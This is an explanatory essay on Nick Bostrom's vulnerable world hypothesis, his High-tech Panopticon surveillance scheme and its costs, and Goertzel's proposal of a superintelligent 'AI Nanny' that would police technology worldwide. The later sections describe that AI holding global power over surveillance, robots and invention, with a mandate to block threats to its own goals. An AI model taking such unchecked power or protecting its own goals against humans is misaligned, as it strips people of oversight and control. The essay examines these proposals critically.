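# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a case for a superintelligent global enforcer

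## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological progress continues, it will at some point give people capabilities that almost certainly wreck civilization, unless policing and global governance are by then far stronger than they are today. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Earlier writers had voiced the same worry, but the scientist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

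Some writers have since argued that if the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, only a superintelligent machine with authority over the whole planet could protect it. That conclusion needs several further premises, most of which are not in Bostrom's paper.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people draw without knowing the color and cannot put a ball back. The closest historical cases he finds are European ocean travel and weaponry, which acted like a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though those peoples had not invented them. He uses "technology" broadly,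 so a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology could also be a black ball.

Bostrom's main illustration starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough.

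Szilard's options in this "easy nukes" world are all poor. His colleagues will keep publishing unless he explains why they should stop, but explaining would spread the secret. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The dismissed physicists then speculate about the reason for the ban and some of them work it out, while scientists abroad find the trick independently. Confiscating the ingredients would not work either, because metal is everywhere and broken glass would lie around for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass. In his pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more, though the knowledge remains available to whoever rebuilds.

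The story shows that nobody in 1933 could have ruled out an easily made nuclear bomb before doing the physics. It is not evidence that such a technology exists, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Chris Anderson, interviewing Bostrom on the TED stage in *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy, nature would have set them off long ago and no one would be here to ask. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. Nielsen expands on this answer, arguing that random processes try only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands matter can look for the dangerous ones.

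Nielsen also describes a planet where this would be true under known chemistry. Its air is carbon dioxide, which normally smothers fire, and its sand is magnesium under a thin layer of oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spreads across the sand. The Earth's long survival is therefore weak evidence about dangers that only deliberate design can produce.

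### The hypothesis in its exact form

Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition is a description of the present world order, and it has three features:

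1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
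3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, both individuals and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual, and how many of them there are is an empirical question.

The anarchy is a matter of degree, and it exists within states as well as between them: even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. A world could leave the default condition by changing any of the three features. The definition includes the word "sufficiently" because how far the world must go depends on the technology. This makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a society survived some terrible invention with modest controls, one might say either that it had left the default condition far enough or that it was never vulnerable. Bostrom's informal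 version settles most such cases because it refers to "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or governance. By that standard, a world that needed only better laboratory licensing was not vulnerable.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. In today's population of about eight billion, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

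The threshold is still far below extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he is asking when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks people might accept either to avoid something like a nuclear holocaust. He has a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Evidence for the ordinary version does not automatically support this stronger one, which matters a good deal if the proposed remedy could itself be permanent.

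Bostrom puts no number on "extremely likely". The phrase is conditional on invention continuing and the default condition persisting, so the hypothesis is not a forecast that civilization will fall. Where the danger comes from malicious individuals, the probability is high because many people could cause a disaster. If each of *n* such people has a small independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent with a million capable people and above 99.99 per cent with ten million. Real people do not act independently, but Bostrom expects the dependence to make matters worse, because a first attack would give others the idea.

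The hypothesis gives no date either. A vulnerability begins when someone discovers the dangerous technology, and ends if an affordable defence arrives or people lose the ability to make the technology. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom calls the remaining option stabilization, which means changing the world order enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe.

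### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape, so this "might not quite rise to the level of a civilizational vulnerability". "Moderately easy bio-doom" does count as Type-1, because a similar team working for a year produces a biological agent, and releasing it at a single point is enough to kill billions.

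The two projects are equally hard but differ in how many teams have to succeed. If each small bomb killed 100,000 people, it would take about 12,000 bombs to reach the 15 per cent threshold, though fewer might be enough if they caused economic collapse. With the pathogen, one successful team is enough, and Bostrom expects that some team would succeed within a few years. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

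A Type-1 vulnerability exists when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or when extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. The original "easy nukes" world is an example of the first case, because hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy a city, though none of them could end civilization alone.

In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if none of them are fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, especially missile submarines, so neither could gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that missile launches had been hard to detect, and that one warhead could destroy other warheads over a wide radius. The side that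 fired first would then have come through fairly intact. Because each side would have known that the other was making the same calculation, fear alone could have started a war that neither wanted.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little of the damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive than it actually is, so ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. He also imagines a private act that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but ruins civilization if half of humanity does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent could tempt that many. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, that would prevent ruin only in worlds where the saving fell between the old threshold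 and the new one.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that leads to accidental devastation by default when people first use it. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically nil, but Bostrom worries that such analyses can contain mistakes. He gives the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for which American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

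He limits this last category to disasters that well-coordinated people would also have caused, because they would have judged the benefits worth the risk. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had gone ahead because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would have driven that decision, so it would count as Type-2a.

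### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. When Anderson asked him in *How civilization could destroy itself* whether humanity lives in a vulnerable world, he answered that it was hard to say. He thought there might well be black balls in the urn, and perhaps golden ones that protect against them, but he did not know which would come out first. In February 2026, in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he called it "possible" that AI and biotechnology would reach a point where they might expose civilization to destruction, but judged that they were still "at least a little bit" away from it.

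The urn metaphor makes this caution easy to miss. One commenter in a forum thread, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, objected that it makes devastation look inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing must eventually reach the black ball, and noted that Bostrom does not say so. The conclusion follows only if the urn contains a black ball, which is the point in dispute. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that capabilities which make the end of civilization near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a range with many positions between them.

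In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson likewise grants that Bostrom never claims the actual world is vulnerable. But he notes that the paper came out while many people in technology were claiming that small groups can do more and more damage, and says he hasn't yet seen a data series showing that trend.

Bostrom writes that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names several considerations against such measures, including despots whom no rebellion can remove and a world government that comes to follow a pernicious ideology. He declines to weigh these considerations, and warns readers that his brevity doesn't mean he thinks they are weak.

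Some readers dispute that this is neutral. In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply insists that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if black balls of a certain kind exist, and quotes the paper's policy summary. Bostrom does write there that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This is a strong claim about what general protection would require, but the paper never concludes that the protection is worth its downsides. In a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said that he had deliberately chosen the Orwellian name "freedom tag" for the wearable camera in his imagined High-tech Panopticon. He also said that his gut sympathies lie with people who defy the state, and that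 he is closer to agnostic about what would be best for the future.

### Where superintelligence comes in

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Hyper intelligence*, a topic page from the engineering society IEEE, distinguishes such a system by its breadth from one that beats people only at a limited set of tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Bostrom treats it as a technical problem, separate from the political problem of governance, because people could misuse even a perfectly aligned machine.

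A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom defined the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), specifying that the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. When Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe restated the hypothesis for a general audience in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), they equated effective global governance with a singleton. They listed a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon and a very robust system of cooperation between states as ways to get one. They took no stand on which of these is best, and they did not include a machine in the list.

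The 2019 paper does not propose a superintelligent ruler. The AI in its surveillance scenario only flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, even a single dominant superpower could in theory supply the global governance. Superintelligence comes up only in the endnotes and in the title of a work he cites. In one endnote, he gives a race to build it as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer in that race must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

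## Why would a vulnerable world need surveillance and global government?

Devastation is the default outcome in a vulnerable world only while invention continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Bostrom therefore considers four possible ways to stabilize such a world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer holds a large population with the usual human spread of them.
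3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He argues that the first two can protect the world only in part, and so arrives at policing and governance by elimination. This argument depends heavily on his standard, which is a general ability to deal with black balls, including ones nobody has foreseen. A measure that works against many of them still doesn't meet that standard.

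### Stopping technology or changing people

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting it completely would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favourable to narrow restraint, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first, since the order matters even if people eventually invent everything that can exist. If destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defence, however, this only buys time. Some critics reply that defence and selective restraint could be enough.

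Changing people's motives looks even less effective against a Type-1 vulnerability, where the danger comes from a few willing individuals. If a single attacker can devastate civilization, the number of willing attackers has to fall to zero. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for such people, would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

He assumes we don't know how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely death tolls. That range spans about four factors of ten. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number of attackers required lies between half the residual's original size and its full original size. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten,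 and 0.3 divided by 4 is between 7 and 8 per cent, which fits his figure. The result would change if people knew more about the technology. For example, if it needed nearly every member of the residual to act, halving their number could be decisive.

Catherine Brewer, in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2022), objects that Bostrom treats attackers with different aims as one group. Some would use mass destruction to get something else, and governments could negotiate with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake will not bargain, but Brewer expects them to be fewer and therefore probably less competent. This is a fair reason to think the residual is smaller than the number of people who threaten violence. The second route still fails as a general solution, because Bostrom's argument is about the people who will not bargain.

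Bostrom does see uses for changing people's motives or selecting people by their motives. If a new technology at first needs specialist equipment, laboratories could screen the few people able to use it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, where the dangerous actors are a handful of states, a more peaceful attitude in even a few of them would help a great deal. A "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

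### Secrecy, materials and deterrence in the "easy nukes" world

Bostrom next considers more specific countermeasures. A convenient test case for them is "easy nukes", the world in which a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery.

Secrecy fails there partly because so many people would have to keep quiet. Suppose 200 physicists work out the trick and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. That person need not be malicious, and might publish to let others work on countermeasures, or because they think a government that justifies harsh measures with secret information has become unaccountable. Bostrom cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's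 writer, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

American law treats all information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the start, whoever produces it. Bostrom notes that most such rules exist to protect military and intelligence secrets, and that scientists' attempts to censor themselves look half-hearted. When some scientists tried to hold back research on avian flu, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He admits this record is skewed, since successful suppression might leave no public trace. But even perfect secrecy would not stop others from making the same discovery independently.

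Restricting materials has worked far better against real nuclear weapons. Bostrom counts only nine states that have them and no non-state group known to possess one. The method depends on a scarce ingredient, which the "easy nukes" scenario lacks. Biology lies somewhere in between. The United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and the controls work better on samples than on information.

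Deterrence fails because the apocalyptic residual consists of people who will accept great harm to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred for this reason. He gives no data for that rate, but in a world of 8.3 billion it would mean more than 8,300 people. If each of them destroyed a city, punishing every one of them afterwards would not save civilization. More careful risk assessment also does little, because it lowers the danger only if it leads somebody to adopt another countermeasure.

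The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing the attack.

### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

Bostrom illustrates intensive preventive policing with an imagined system that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. It works in five steps:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that face in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors do the same job, which includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.
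2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software interprets them in real time, using the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station that operates around the clock. A human "freedom officer" there watches and listens.
4. The officer chooses a response. This may be a question to the wearer through the tag or a request for a better view, or the officer may send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit.
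5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police can make an arrest or the authorities can impose another penalty.

The system also blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and monitors the officers. Bostrom offers these details only as illustrations. In one variation, the software sends an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive the full version if at least 10 of them think it deserves a closer look. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras can see whatever the wearer types or reads on a screen.

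Bostrom says that whether this would stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. "Easy nukes" is a hard case by all three measures. Ordinary homes contain glass, metal and batteries, so the software would have to pick out one dangerous arrangement of them among countless innocent ones, which could cause false alarms. If assembly takes minutes, the officer would also have almost no time to ask questions. The system would have many more chances to catch a team that needs a year to produce a pathogen. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could already handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

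### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the annual cost fell to around $140 per person. He doesn't derive the $140 from the price of cameras, data storage or staff, so it is a target price, not an estimate of what the system would cost.

The claim holds on current figures. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, which would make the annual bill $1.16 trillion. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion, which lowers the bill by about 1 per cent. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output for the year in dollars at market exchange rates and also at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

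| Measure of world GDP, 2026 | World output | Share needed at $140 each | Price per person equal to 1 per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | 0.92 per cent | $152 |
| Purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | 0.52 per cent | $268 |

Bostrom doesn't say which measure of world output he used, but the choice mattered in 2019. By the IMF figures, 1 per cent of that year's output at market exchange rates was $885 billion. At $140 each, that would have covered 6.3 billion people, well short of everyone alive. At purchasing power parity, 1 per cent would have covered 10 billion. The claim now holds on both measures, but partly because of inflation. At market exchange rates, it would fail again if the price per person rose above $152, an increase of 9 per cent, and American consumer prices have risen by far more than that since 2019. However, the falling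 price of cameras and computing would reduce the price per person.

Market exchange rates are probably better for estimating the cost of equipment, since chips and cameras trade internationally, while purchasing power parity suits local officers' wages. Either way, a world average doesn't show who would have to pay. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of national output. Such a country could not realistically run the system unless richer ones paid for it, so funding alone would require an international agreement.

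Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on using the cameras against ordinary crime. The hypothesis supports a much narrower power, which Bostrom describes as the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. A system used only to prevent mass destruction would be easier to justify to critics but would lose most of the savings.

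### Why policing alone is not enough

Even perfect surveillance inside every country would not protect the world from governments. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, states themselves have reasons to attack, and watching their citizens doesn't remove them. He thinks better domestic control could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. It might also help, for instance by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he sees no reason to count on that.

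In the "worse global warming" scenario, emissions build up slowly, so the authorities can punish polluters afterwards rather than intercept them, and can tolerate a few who escape. The problem is instead getting enough states to adopt the rules, because each would prefer the others to bear the cost.

Policing and governance are both necessary when a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions. If every country but one intercepts such attempts, an attacker can work in the remaining country and the disease will still spread to the others. Bostrom concludes that even one refusal would be unacceptable, including one by a well-run democracy whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Brewer makes the same point in her criticism of the surveillance proposal, and adds that an attacker may be able to trigger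 a catastrophe remotely in a country that does have surveillance. Partial coverage could push attackers towards unwatched countries. It could also produce intelligence that protects those countries, but she doubts that this effect would be large.

If one country refuses to police its population, the danger to other countries depends on the weapon. In the "easy nukes" scenario, that country would mainly endanger its own cities, unless attackers carried bombs across its borders. Other countries could partly protect themselves with border controls. Border controls would not contain a contagious disease that kills billions, so the claim that one country's refusal defeats the whole effort is strongest for that kind of weapon.

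Bostrom proposes an authority that can bind states. With effective global governance, he writes, the solution to "safe first strike" becomes trivial. The authority would forbid the attack, dismantle all nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, though it could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. The solution is trivial only because "effective" already means that states must obey, and he says little about how to create such an authority.

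Readers sometimes leave global governance out of the argument. Brewer set the argument out as a series of premises, the last of which was that worldwide surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk. A commenter under *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, who worked for Bostrom but was giving a personal view, replied that the argument in Bostrom's paper requires both surveillance and effective global governance.

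The global governance Bostrom describes must be able to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development of possible black balls and manage the very worst problems of shared resources. It need not be a full world government. It does not have to settle trade disputes, protect rights or even act by fully legitimate means. A dominant superpower would qualify if it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Bostrom notes that this might be faster than negotiation, and that a country with such an advantage would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance.

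Bostrom claims that surveillance and global government together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but not all. Type-0 vulnerabilities, the accidental kind, are the clearest exception, because a world authority could also misjudge a risk. He says in an endnote that powerful surveillance might make leaders either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

### Why the system might have to exist in advance

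Bostrom also answers those who accept all this but would wait until a real black ball appears. He begins with the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and could have reduced the risk substantially by giving up most of their weapons. Instead, he estimates, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom calls it "rather shaky ground" for the fate of civilization to hope, as an optimist may, that a greater danger would have created a greater will to act. He acknowledges, however, that governments dealt successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol.

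International agreements are slow even when the stakes are obvious. Governments have to understand the problem, negotiate terms and build institutions, and one country may withdraw its support by the time another is ready to join. The time between a clear warning and disaster could be short. Bostrom notes that the world could even need protection before the danger is clear to everyone. This could happen if people can plausibly deny the threat, or if explaining it in public would teach attackers how to carry it out.

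Policing has the same difficulty, because the Panopticon would take many years to build even once it had political support. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and that a blogger, a week later, explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, so they could only switch on a system that already existed.

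Bostrom therefore considers a standby system, which governments would build in advance but use at far below full capacity. Having that capacity would be enough to take the world out of one part of the semi-anarchic default condition. It would also carry some of the dangers of full surveillance from the first day, above all what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He hopes that designs that require the consent of several independent parties could reduce that risk.

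A standby surveillance system that could be activated with only hours of warning would be very close to one in full use. People would already need to be wearing the tags or living among the sensors, and the monitoring stations would need trained staff. The software would also have to recognize a method of attack that nobody knew about the day before.

The timing argument is also stronger for some black balls than for others. Bostrom expects that some would be hard to use at first, and that years might pass before an average person could master them. In those cases, screening the specialists who could use them could protect the world while governments built stronger protections. The case for building early depends on inventions that go from discovery to widespread use almost at once.

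Bostrom thinks surveillance is growing faster and more steadily than global governance. He thinks advertising, convenience and crime prevention could take society most of the way to a Panopticon, even if no government decided to build one. A frightening attack could take it there more abruptly. He expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such a demonstration of the danger, people might never be willing to act.

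### Necessary for general protection, but is it desirable?

Bostrom's case for the Panopticon is only pro tanto, so it leaves open whether such a system would be desirable overall. Press coverage has nonetheless presented it as his recommendation. Futurism's *Big Brother*, for instance, reported that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* called the proposal a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author conceded in the comments that this was sloppy and that Bostrom's case was "pro-tanto", not "all things considered".

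Bostrom's claim that surveillance and global government are necessary applies only to general protection. If the urn contains only one black ball, and it is a pathogen that people can make only with a particular machine, controlling that machine might be enough. Bostrom cares about a general ability because nobody knows in advance which case is real. Yet he advises anyone trying to stabilize the world to consider starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and improving whistleblower protection. He warns that these cover only some scenarios and may not last.

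A person can agree that only worldwide surveillance and global governance would protect against every easily made weapon, and still choose partial protection. The choice depends on how likely the worst inventions are and how much harm the remedy would do. Some of that harm would occur even if no such invention were possible, because people would live under the system either way.

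## Why might the enforcer have to be a superintelligence?

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, AI only flags suspicious behaviour for human officers, and the scheme doesn't require a machine more intelligent than they are. The case for a superintelligent enforcer therefore also depends on the claim that people couldn't run such a system well enough or couldn't be trusted with it.

Two writers made this claim before Bostrom's paper appeared in *Global Policy* in November 2019. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2011, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, later proposed a "supersingleton" in a book chapter. Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, recalls that Torres discussed the chapter at a research programme in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2017, and the book was out by the following summer. Neither proposal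 is therefore simply a deduction from the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) discusses the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world in unpredictable ways. He wants a Singularity eventually but thinks nobody yet knows how to make one go well. The AI Nanny would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked that out.

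Like Bostrom, Goertzel arrives at his proposal by elimination. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel doubts that regulators could enforce this, because they are slow and destructive technology keeps getting cheaper. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel expects that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity and carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly as it improved itself. Goertzel replies that nobody has any idea how to do that.

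He sums up his case in five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will increasingly lack the capability to monitor technology worldwide and head off radically dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would predictably bring about a good Singularity.
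5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last premise a value judgement and the others empirical claims that are likely but not certain. He concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is "probably a good idea".

The case for a machine rather than a better-equipped government depends on the claim that humans will be less and less able to monitor technology. Goertzel says recent trends strongly imply this. But when critics object that worldwide surveillance is too hard to build, he replies that it is advancing very fast for reasons unrelated to any AI Nanny. If so, human governments will have it too, which is a reason to doubt the claim. His premises also compare the AI Nanny with a more ambitious AI, but never with human police who use weaker AI.

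His example of the danger is a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who join forces with terrorists. He admits it isn't obvious why they would. The example shows how much damage a skilled group might do, but a plot that large would be hard to hide, since ordinary police would have many chances to find an informer. A lone attacker or a team of five would make a better case for superhuman policing.

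The machine Goertzel describes would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. He calls this "mildly superhuman", though a being with that advantage would surpass people in nearly every field. It would be connected to surveillance systems both online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. Those goals would include:

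- strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water, housing and other useful goods;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
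- openness to thoughtful humans who suggest that it is misreading its goals;
- a duty to give up its power to a more intelligent AI after 200 years at most.

The machine would manage much of the world's welfare, and it could block any invention that might interfere with that work. This job is much broader than preventing mass murder. Bostrom's argument for policing covers only acts that almost everyone condemns, so it would not justify most of these powers.

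The time limit is also weaker than it looks. At the end of the term, the AI Nanny would hand power to another AI rather than back to human governments. Goertzel calls the 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and suggests that if the hard problems were still unsolved by then, people might launch the AI Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they were solved after 20 years, he accepts that everyone would have to wait the other 180, although his original wording, "within 200 years", seems to allow an earlier handover.

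Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presents the AI Nanny partly as a prediction. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity or human-level AI gives up the effort. Goertzel offers the AI Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. In this version, its makers might intend it to delay the Singularity or to prevent one forever. Permanent prevention would conflict with his earlier premise that a permanent constraint is undesirable.

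### Could anyone build and install it?

Goertzel thought in 2011 that an AI Nanny could exist in "a couple decades", which would mean the early 2030s, if people made an effort he compared to the Manhattan Project. He cited a survey at a 2009 research conference in which a good share of the experts thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades.

Goertzel separated the difficulty of building a slightly superhuman AI from that of turning it into a nanny. He argued that the second task would be manageable if the AI had explicitly written goals, like the systems he was working on. It might be much harder if the AI closely copied the human brain and its designers only weakly understood how it represented things. AI has since advanced mainly through neural networks that learn from data. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety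 Problem*, described such networks as the field's greatest source of success. These networks don't copy the brain closely, but their designers don't write out their goals explicitly either. Goertzel's confidence about the second task therefore rests on a kind of AI that has not led the field.

An AI Nanny also faces the political objection that it would require a world government. Goertzel answers, "yes it would … sort of". He suggests that some party could build the AI Nanny and impose it without everyone else's permission, or that the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do today. He finds both conceivable, and expects cooperation to come much more easily once leaders see how serious the risks are. Bostrom's example of the Cold War gives reason to doubt this, since both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war and still built up tens of thousands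 of warheads.

Turchin and colleagues think a united world government may have to exist before anyone can create an AI Nanny, and that such a government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. They suggest that one country might gain overwhelming military superiority without advanced AI, for example with nanotechnological weapons. Or a frightening failure, such as a computer virus with limited AI that wrecks infrastructure in many countries, might persuade most states to give up their sovereignty to the United Nations for this purpose. They also suggest uniting most of the world peacefully and bringing in the remaining "rogue states" by force.

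One reason for wanting a superintelligent enforcer is that states can't agree on how to police the world, but creating one peacefully would require them to agree on something even more drastic. If governments could cooperate closely enough to hand power to a machine, they might also be able to run a worldwide policing system themselves. A defender of the argument has to show that they could do the first but not the second. That is possible, because a single agreement may be easier than centuries of cooperation, and a machine might keep the agreement from breaking down. However, Goertzel doesn't make this case.

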